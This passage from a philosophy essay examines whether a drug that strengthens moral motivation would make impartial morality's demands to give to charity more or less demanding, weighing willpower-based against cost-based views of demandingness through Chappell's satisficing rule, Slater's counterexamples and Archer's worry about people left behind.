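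If the donor lacks persistence rather than sympathy, a drug that improves self-control might help her more. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* mentions methylphenidate (Ritalin), which people take for attention disorders, as a possible moral enhancer for someone whose poor impulse control harms others. But the donor's problem is milder, and better self-control would help a miser keep his money just as much as it would help her give.

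### Would people take it?

Even a treatment that passed every test would be useless if nobody wanted it. Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin (2008) asked healthy young people which traits they would be willing to enhance with a drug. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are than traits such as memory. Very few wanted to enhance their kindness or empathy.

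This fits the later survey by Jessie Sun and Goodwin, in which people wanted to change their moral traits less than their anxiety or sociability. It also fits experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014), who found that people regard moral character as more important to someone's identity than memory or intelligence. Some people may therefore feel that a pill for kindness would turn them into someone else, while others may think they are already kind enough.

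Moral objections weren't the main reason for the reluctance. In the study by Riis and colleagues, people's views about whether an enhancement was morally acceptable predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves. The drugs were hypothetical, and healthy young people have less reason than most to want a new prescription. Someone who had tried and failed for years to give more might answer differently.

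People also became as interested in changing fundamental traits as in changing others when an advertisement promised that the drug would enable them to be who they really were, instead of making them more than that. The donor could honestly think of such a drug in this way because she already believes that she should give far more than she does, but the dentist could not, because she already lives up to her own standards.

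## Would stronger motivation make morality less demanding?

Suppose somebody invents the drug that researchers have so far failed to find, and the donor takes it. She now gives $70,000 a year without a struggle. She might say that impartial morality no longer demands much of her. Her sister might point to the small flat the donor now lives in and say that morality demands as much of her as ever. Who is right depends on whether a duty is demanding because of the well-being a person loses by doing it or because of the willpower she needs to do it.

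### Cost and difficulty

Most philosophers who argue about demandingness measure it by how much a person would lose. In Sobel's example, Joe's complaint is that he would lose a kidney, not that he would find it hard to sign the consent form. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell argues that difficulty is the better measure and compares two situations. In one, a person who has never considered giving away much money could save many lives by donating part of her savings to GiveWell-recommended charities. In the other, she has scheduled the same donation while sleepwalking. She dreamed about it, so she is already somewhat used to the idea when she wakes and discovers that the transfer is real, and she only has to let it go through.

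She loses the same savings either way, but Chappell thinks it is more demanding to require the donation than to require her not to cancel the transfer. To donate, she has to act against her habits and her picture of herself. He isn't relying on the act-omission doctrine. If she found it just as hard to leave the transfer alone, he would call the two requirements equally demanding.

He is surely right about which is harder, but it doesn't follow that she has a duty in only one of the cases. Many people would say that she may cancel a large transfer she never meant to make, because it is her money. If only difficulty mattered, she could have a duty to give up her savings after a bank's mistake simply because she happened to feel relaxed about losing them.

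Exercise is a better example for Chappell. A lazy man may know that he will feel better during and after a run and still struggle to put his shoes on. Running doesn't make him worse off on balance, but it is hard. Chappell means mental effort, which includes getting to the gym but not lifting the weights. Someone could reply that the struggle is unpleasant and so reduces the man's well-being, but Chappell thinks this unpleasantness is too slight to explain why exercise feels like such a burden.

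Chappell also uses difficulty to answer Sobel's question about whose losses count. If demandingness depended on loss, a theory that let Joe keep both kidneys should seem very demanding for Sally, who dies. Chappell says it doesn't because nobody has told Sally to do anything hard. This may be how people use the word "demanding", but it doesn't explain why Joe's reluctance should count for more than Sally's life. Milder moral theories can also be hard for the poor to follow. Commonsense morality normally forbids a hungry man to steal food from his rich neighbour, and he may need more willpower to obey than the donor needs to give.

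McElwee (2023), in *Cost and Psychological Difficulty*, treats difficulty as an aspect of demandingness that matters alongside cost and doesn't reduce to it. He uses difficulty to explain why people may favour themselves over others, their loved ones over strangers, and their short-term good over their long-term good. Cost explains the last of these least well, because someone who puts off going to the dentist is usually worse off overall.

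Defenders of the older view answer that difficulty makes a duty more demanding only when it leads to further harm or loss for the person. That answer fits a donor who wears herself out fighting temptation every month, but not the lazy runner, whose struggle is over in a minute and who is glad of it afterwards.

### A ceiling on willpower

Chappell's version of satisficing, which limits the effort people must make, rests on this idea of difficulty. His rule is:

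*An act is permissible if and only if no alternative does more good at a willpower cost of up to X, or up to the willpower cost of the act itself if that is greater.*

X is the most willpower that morality can require of this person at this time. The rule doesn't require anyone to try hard, and a person who can do more good with less effort must do so. Someone who chooses to go beyond X must still do as much good as she can with the effort she makes.

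Suppose X is 10 and the donor has three options. Giving nothing takes no willpower, giving 10 per cent of her income takes 8 units, and giving 30 per cent takes 20. It would be wrong for her to give nothing, because giving 10 per cent does more good and is within the ceiling. But she need not give more than 10 per cent, because the only better option takes 20 units.

If a drug halves the effort, giving 30 per cent takes 10 units, which is just within the ceiling, so it becomes her duty. She must then give another $20,000 a year. On the logarithmic scale, doing her duty reduces her well-being by more than three times as much as before, and it takes 10 units of willpower instead of 8. By either measure, the drug has made morality more demanding for her.

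This assumes that the ceiling stays at 10, but Chappell makes it depend on "adequate moral concern". He starts from the view that people deserve blame when they act with too little concern for others. He takes a person's concern to combine how much she values other people's welfare with how much effort she will make to promote it. The ceiling, X, is the effort she must be willing to make to count as adequately concerned. A selfish man values others very little, so he has to make up for it with effort, and his ceiling is high. This prevents people from escaping their duties by being selfish. If he becomes kinder, so that decent behaviour takes a quarter of the willpower it used to, his ceiling also falls to a quarter, so he still has to do much the same things, but they are easier.

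So if the drug works by making the donor care more about strangers, her ceiling should fall too. If it falls to 5, giving 10 per cent is still enough, and meeting her duty takes 4 units of effort instead of 8, which makes morality half as demanding by Chappell's measure.

| Situation | Effort to give 10% | Effort to give 30% | Ceiling X | She must give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drug | 8 | 20 | 10 | 10% |
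| Effort halves, ceiling stays | 4 | 10 | 10 | 30% |
| Effort and ceiling both halve | 4 | 10 | 5 | 10% |
| Giving takes no effort at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |

The result is less clear if the drug makes giving easier without making her care more, perhaps by dulling her fear of having less money. She values strangers no more than before, so she presumably still has to make up for her limited concern with the same willingness to try, and the ceiling stays near 10. In that case, a drug that only removes her reluctance would increase what she must give, while one that improved her motives might not.

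The last row of the table reflects Chappell's view that people who can do the most good with no effort at all have to do it. This creates an odd jump in what is required. As long as the effort and the ceiling shrink together, giving 30 per cent takes twice the permitted effort, however small both become, so she isn't required to give that much. When both reach zero, she has to give 30 per cent, or the full $70,000 if that takes no effort either. Chappell doesn't think this would burden a perfect altruist, who would only be following her own impulses.

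People also use willpower for nonmoral goals, such as training for a marathon. That effort could usually do more good elsewhere, so the rule seems to forbid it. Chappell regards this as the most serious objection to his view. He tentatively replies that most people would find it extremely hard to follow a policy of never making an effort for their own projects. This reply is reasonable for ordinary people, but a drug might make the policy easy to follow. Chappell accepts that people who can follow it easily should give up their hobbies, which would make them similar to Wolf's moral saints.

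The units of willpower are only an illustration, and nobody knows how to measure them. According to *The “Effort Elephant” in the Room*, researchers in psychology, economics and neuroscience still don't know what cognitive effort is, and some define it in opposite ways. What a drug would have to do depends on what effort is. *When do we experience effort?* proposes that people feel effort when they resist a signal such as hunger, fatigue or anxiety. If so, a drug that strengthened the donor's self-control without weakening her desire for a new kitchen might help her give without making it feel any easier. Bermúdez, in *What is the feeling of effort about?*, argues instead that the feeling represents an action's subjective mental and physical costs. On that view, cost and difficulty may be harder to separate than Chappell supposes.

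### When slightly more effort would do far more good

In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater accepts that Chappell's rule avoids the standard objections to satisficing, but constructs new cases against it. He starts from Joe Horton's example of two children in a collapsing building. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child or save both, and either rescue will crush both his arms. It seems that he may do nothing, since the sacrifice is so large, but that he may not save only one child when he could save both at no extra cost. Chappell's rule gives the right answer in both respects.

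Slater then changes one detail so that the second child has a cold, and the thought of catching it makes saving both children very slightly harder. Saving one child is now the most good the passer-by can do at that level of effort, so the rule lets him leave the other to die.

In another case, a woman can save ten people on a runaway trolley by pushing a heavy sandbag in front of it, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that his body falls on the track. She would lose her legs reaching either the sandbag or the gun, so she is allowed to do nothing. But the rule also permits her to shoot Bob if she finds that slightly easier.

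Suppose the donor has done her duty and decides to give another $10,000. A health charity could save two or three more lives with it, but she is fond of the opera, and giving to the health charity would take slightly more willpower. Chappell's rule allows her to give the money to the opera.

Chappell says that nobody may do a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount, so he needs to amend the rule. Slater considers requiring people who exceed the ceiling to do the most good they can at *roughly* the effort they make. Suppose a man finds any gift from £50 to £99 about equally hard, but finds £100 noticeably harder. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, he would have to give £99, which saves one child and buys some toys, but not the extra pound. If he has to compare again after each increase, every small step leads to another, and he may end up giving nearly everything,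 while a man who did only the minimum could stop there.

A more promising amendment compares the extra good with the extra effort, much as Weber compares extra good with extra burdens. It handles the case of the child who has a cold, because saving a life is worth far more than a little extra effort. But Slater imagines that the woman at the trolley hates Bob so much that choosing the sandbag would take enormous willpower. Under the amendment, her hatred would then help make the murder permissible. Chappell might reply that malice raises her ceiling, since nobody who acts on it has adequate concern for others.

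We could avoid relying on that reply by measuring difficulty by the effort a typical person would need, so that her hatred wouldn't excuse her. But Chappell's argument for difficulty was about what a demand is like for the person who faces it, so Slater thinks this change would remove much of the reason for holding the view. Under the new measure, a drug that only the donor took would also leave her duties as they were, while a drug that most people took could change everyone's duties, including those of people who refused it.

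Slater had earlier objected that the rule is too strict about small acts of generosity. Suppose a man takes his mother out to dinner when he could have stayed at home. Under the rule, he does wrong if he chooses his favourite restaurant and hers would have produced slightly more total happiness. Slater now concedes that a defender of the rule could accept this as a very minor wrong. The cases in which the rule permits too much are more serious, because there it allows a person to let someone die to avoid a trivial effort.

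### Two enhanced donors

Two hypothetical women, Nora and Iris, have the same income as the donor, and each starts giving $70,000 a year after treatment. Nora's drug removes her reluctance. She hardly feels tempted to keep the money when she makes the transfer, but for the rest of the month she misses her old home, her holidays and the friends she can't afford to visit. Iris's treatment changes what she cares about. She now counts other people's good as part of her own, so a child's recovery in Togo is good for her in the same way her nephew's would be.

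Giving has become less difficult for both women, but less costly only for Iris. Nora still goes from $100,000 to $30,000 and loses as much by it as she would have without the drug. Morality has therefore become less demanding for both women if only difficulty matters, but for Iris alone if only cost matters. On McElwee's view, it is less demanding for Nora in terms of difficulty and just as demanding in terms of cost.

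Chappell discusses a case similar to Nora's. Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions and must choose between saving his best friend and saving five strangers. He feels no resistance to saving the strangers, though he knows that once the pill wears off he will be devastated for the rest of his life. Chappell thinks that if saving the five is morally best, Adam has to do it.

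Many people would call this a terrible thing to require of him, even if he finds the choice easy at the time. Chappell expects that most of them also reject impartial morality and think Adam ought to be loyal to his friend. But suppose Nora could sign away her house during the hour when her drug is strongest. Signing would take no effort, and the next day she would have nowhere to live. A duty to sign would be demanding whatever we think about friendship, so McElwee seems right to keep both measures. Chappell admits that one could combine them but prefers not to, partly because it is hard to say how much weight each should get.

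If Iris divides $70,000 in cash among many people who live on $1,000 a year, the logarithmic scale implies that the gift does them about 58 times as much good as it does her harm. She would be no worse off if she shared in their good enough for about one fifty-eighth of their gain to count as a gain for her.

After the treatment, she would presumably share in strangers' losses as well as their gains. If one fifty-eighth of every stranger's loss counted as hers, 58 deaths would be as bad for her as her own, and malaria kills more children than that every two hours. Giving would leave her no worse off than keeping the money, but the treatment itself would have made her life far worse. To avoid this, the treatment would have to let her share in the good she does without sharing in all the suffering she can't prevent.

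Even then, Iris's new preferences might only hide what she has lost. Whether they do depends on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, she has lost nothing once she enjoys giving as much as she used to enjoy spending. If it is getting what one wants, she has lost nothing once she stops wanting what she gave up and gets what she now wants. But some philosophers think that things such as friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them. On that view, Iris is worse off if she hardly sees her friends, even if she no longer minds.

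We judge other changes of preference in both ways. A man who loses his taste for cigarettes has no reason to regret it. But a woman who has learned to expect no schooling and no say in whom she marries is badly off, even if she feels content. The cigarettes were good for the man only because he craved them, while schooling would be good for the woman whether or not she wanted it. By this test, the treatment removes Iris's loss when she stops wanting a new kitchen, but only hides it when she stops missing her friends. So Iris may lose less than Nora but still lose something.

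Making everyone like Iris wouldn't answer the objection that impartial morality is too demanding. York argues that we should judge how demanding a moral theory is by what it would require in other possible worlds as well as the actual one. In a world without the treatment, impartial morality would still require $70,000 from a woman who minded losing it. So the treatment might give Iris less reason to complain, but it wouldn't satisfy critics who think a theory is mistaken if it could require so much of anyone. York's argument also raises a problem for those critics, because commonsense morality might be extremely demanding in some possible worlds too.

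### Would people have to give more?

Enhancement might also raise the amount that people have to give. The philosopher Nicholas Agar makes a related argument about acts that most people find repugnant. Utilitarianism seems to imply, for example, that a surgeon should secretly kill one patient if his organs would save five others. Utilitarians often reconcile their theory with common sense by pointing to human limits. Surgeons who tried to work out when to kill would make terrible mistakes, so they should never consider it. Agar points out that enhancement could remove such limits, and with them the utilitarians' reason for agreeing with common sense.

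This argument extends to sacrifice only if a human weakness limits what people must give and the treatment removes that weakness. Both conditions can hold on the two-level view. A drug that prevented burnout would put the donor in the position of her tougher twin, who has to give the full $70,000 a year. Better reasoning alone wouldn't have this effect, because her smaller donation doesn't result from a miscalculation. Stronger motives also wouldn't reduce the $30,000 she needs to keep her job.

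Other limits on the duty to help would respond differently:

- Murphy's fair share stays at $1,860 for both Nora and Iris, because the treatments change neither the need nor the number of people who could help.
- Under Scheffler's prerogative, Nora may refuse whenever she could before, because her loss is the same. Iris may have no loss to give extra weight to, and would then have to give the full $70,000.
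- Treating one woman wouldn't change Hooker's rules, but treating nearly everyone could justify a much stricter code, because people would accept it more easily.

So a drug that made giving less of a burden could increase a person's duty to give, even under a theory designed to protect her from large burdens. This isn't necessarily unfair to Iris. She has to give more because giving no longer harms her, just as a rich person has to give more because she can better afford it.

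Enhancing people's abilities could also increase what morality requires of them. In *Enhanced Consequentialism*, Regina Rini discusses a cartoon in which Superman has to spend his life turning a turbine because nothing else he could do would produce as much good. Rini then imagines a pill that would give a moral philosopher the talents of a successful hedge-fund manager. A consequentialist philosopher would have to take it, change careers and give away the profits. Someone who could take a treatment to become stronger might have to spend her life unloading aid in disaster areas.

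If such a pill raised the donor's income after tax to $200,000, she would have to give away $170,000 and live on the same $30,000, and she might have to spend her days doing work she disliked. A reader of the post commented that most people in rich countries already have superpowers of a sort, because they can save so many lives. Rini agreed that consequentialism already faced this objection, but argued that enhancement would make the objection stronger. The burden might eventually lighten if enhancement spread far enough to lift the poor out of poverty.

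### People who go without

Widespread enhancement would also affect people who didn't take it. Douglas expected them to benefit from living among people with better motives. Archer, in *Moral Enhancement and Those Left Behind*, agrees, but argues that it would also harm them, because people judge each other partly by what most people manage to do. If most people became more generous, the rest would find it harder to earn praise and avoid blame. Archer quotes John Stuart Mill, who thought that duty expands as society improves, because "uncommon virtue becomes common virtue" and people then come to expect it.

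Suppose people give 1.7 per cent of their income on average, and one man gives 3 per cent. His friends consider him generous. Half the population then takes a drug and starts giving 10 per cent. The average rises to nearly 6 per cent, and the same man now seems rather mean, although he still gives 3 per cent.

Archer's argument doesn't require duties to change. Even if everyone ought to give as much as possible, we might blame only those who give less than most people do. Singer's strong principle bases the required amount on need rather than on what people usually give, so a more generous society would change whom we blame without making the principle stricter. Commonsense morality follows custom more closely, so its duties might grow in such a society.

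Some people would lose more than others. Archer imagines a drug that helps people control their temper. Most people who didn't take it would still benefit, because they would face fewer angry outbursts. But a bad-tempered man who couldn't take it might lose more than he gained, because others would become less willing to excuse his outbursts.

Enhanced people might be kind enough to expect less of everyone else, but Archer replies that this would create two classes, with the enhanced treating the others like children and preferring each other as friends, spouses and employees. Another possible reply is that people who object to being left behind should take the drug. But some might be unable to get it, and others might have reasonable worries about its safety or object to interfering with their bodies.

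These costs deserve some weight, but they are small compared with what famine relief could gain. Suppose five million of the ten million rich people in the fair-share example each raised their giving from $1,700 to $10,000. They would give an extra $41.5 billion a year, slightly more than the fall in official aid between 2024 and 2025. It would be hard to justify giving up that money to protect the other five million from seeming mean. Those five million might also give more, if Schwitzgebel is right that people aim to be about as good as their peers.

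The mere existence of a drug that strengthened moral motivation could make people more responsible for what they fail to do. At present, someone who can't bring herself to give may have a partial excuse. If every pharmacy sold a safe, cheap and effective drug, she could no longer say she had no way to change this. Similarly, we hold drunk drivers responsible because they chose to drink, even if they couldn't help reacting slowly afterwards. But drunk drivers have made themselves worse than they normally are, which someone who declines the drug has not done. If people were responsible for every improvement they could have made to themselves, there would be almost no limit to what they had to do.

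Philosophers also disagree about how much blame a morally enhanced person deserves when she fails. Suppose Iris and her neighbour both give nothing to strangers for a year, although Iris now cares deeply about strangers and her neighbour never has. If blame depends on what people are able to do, Iris deserves more, because giving would have been much easier for her. That seems unfair, since she would have deserved less blame if she had cared less. If blame depends on how much concern people's behaviour reveals, her neighbour deserves more.

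An effective drug would bring these views closer together. If the neighbour could have taken it, even those who think blame requires ability can blame him for remaining unable to care. But they would first have to show that he could have seen a reason to take it, and a man who cares nothing for strangers may not see one.
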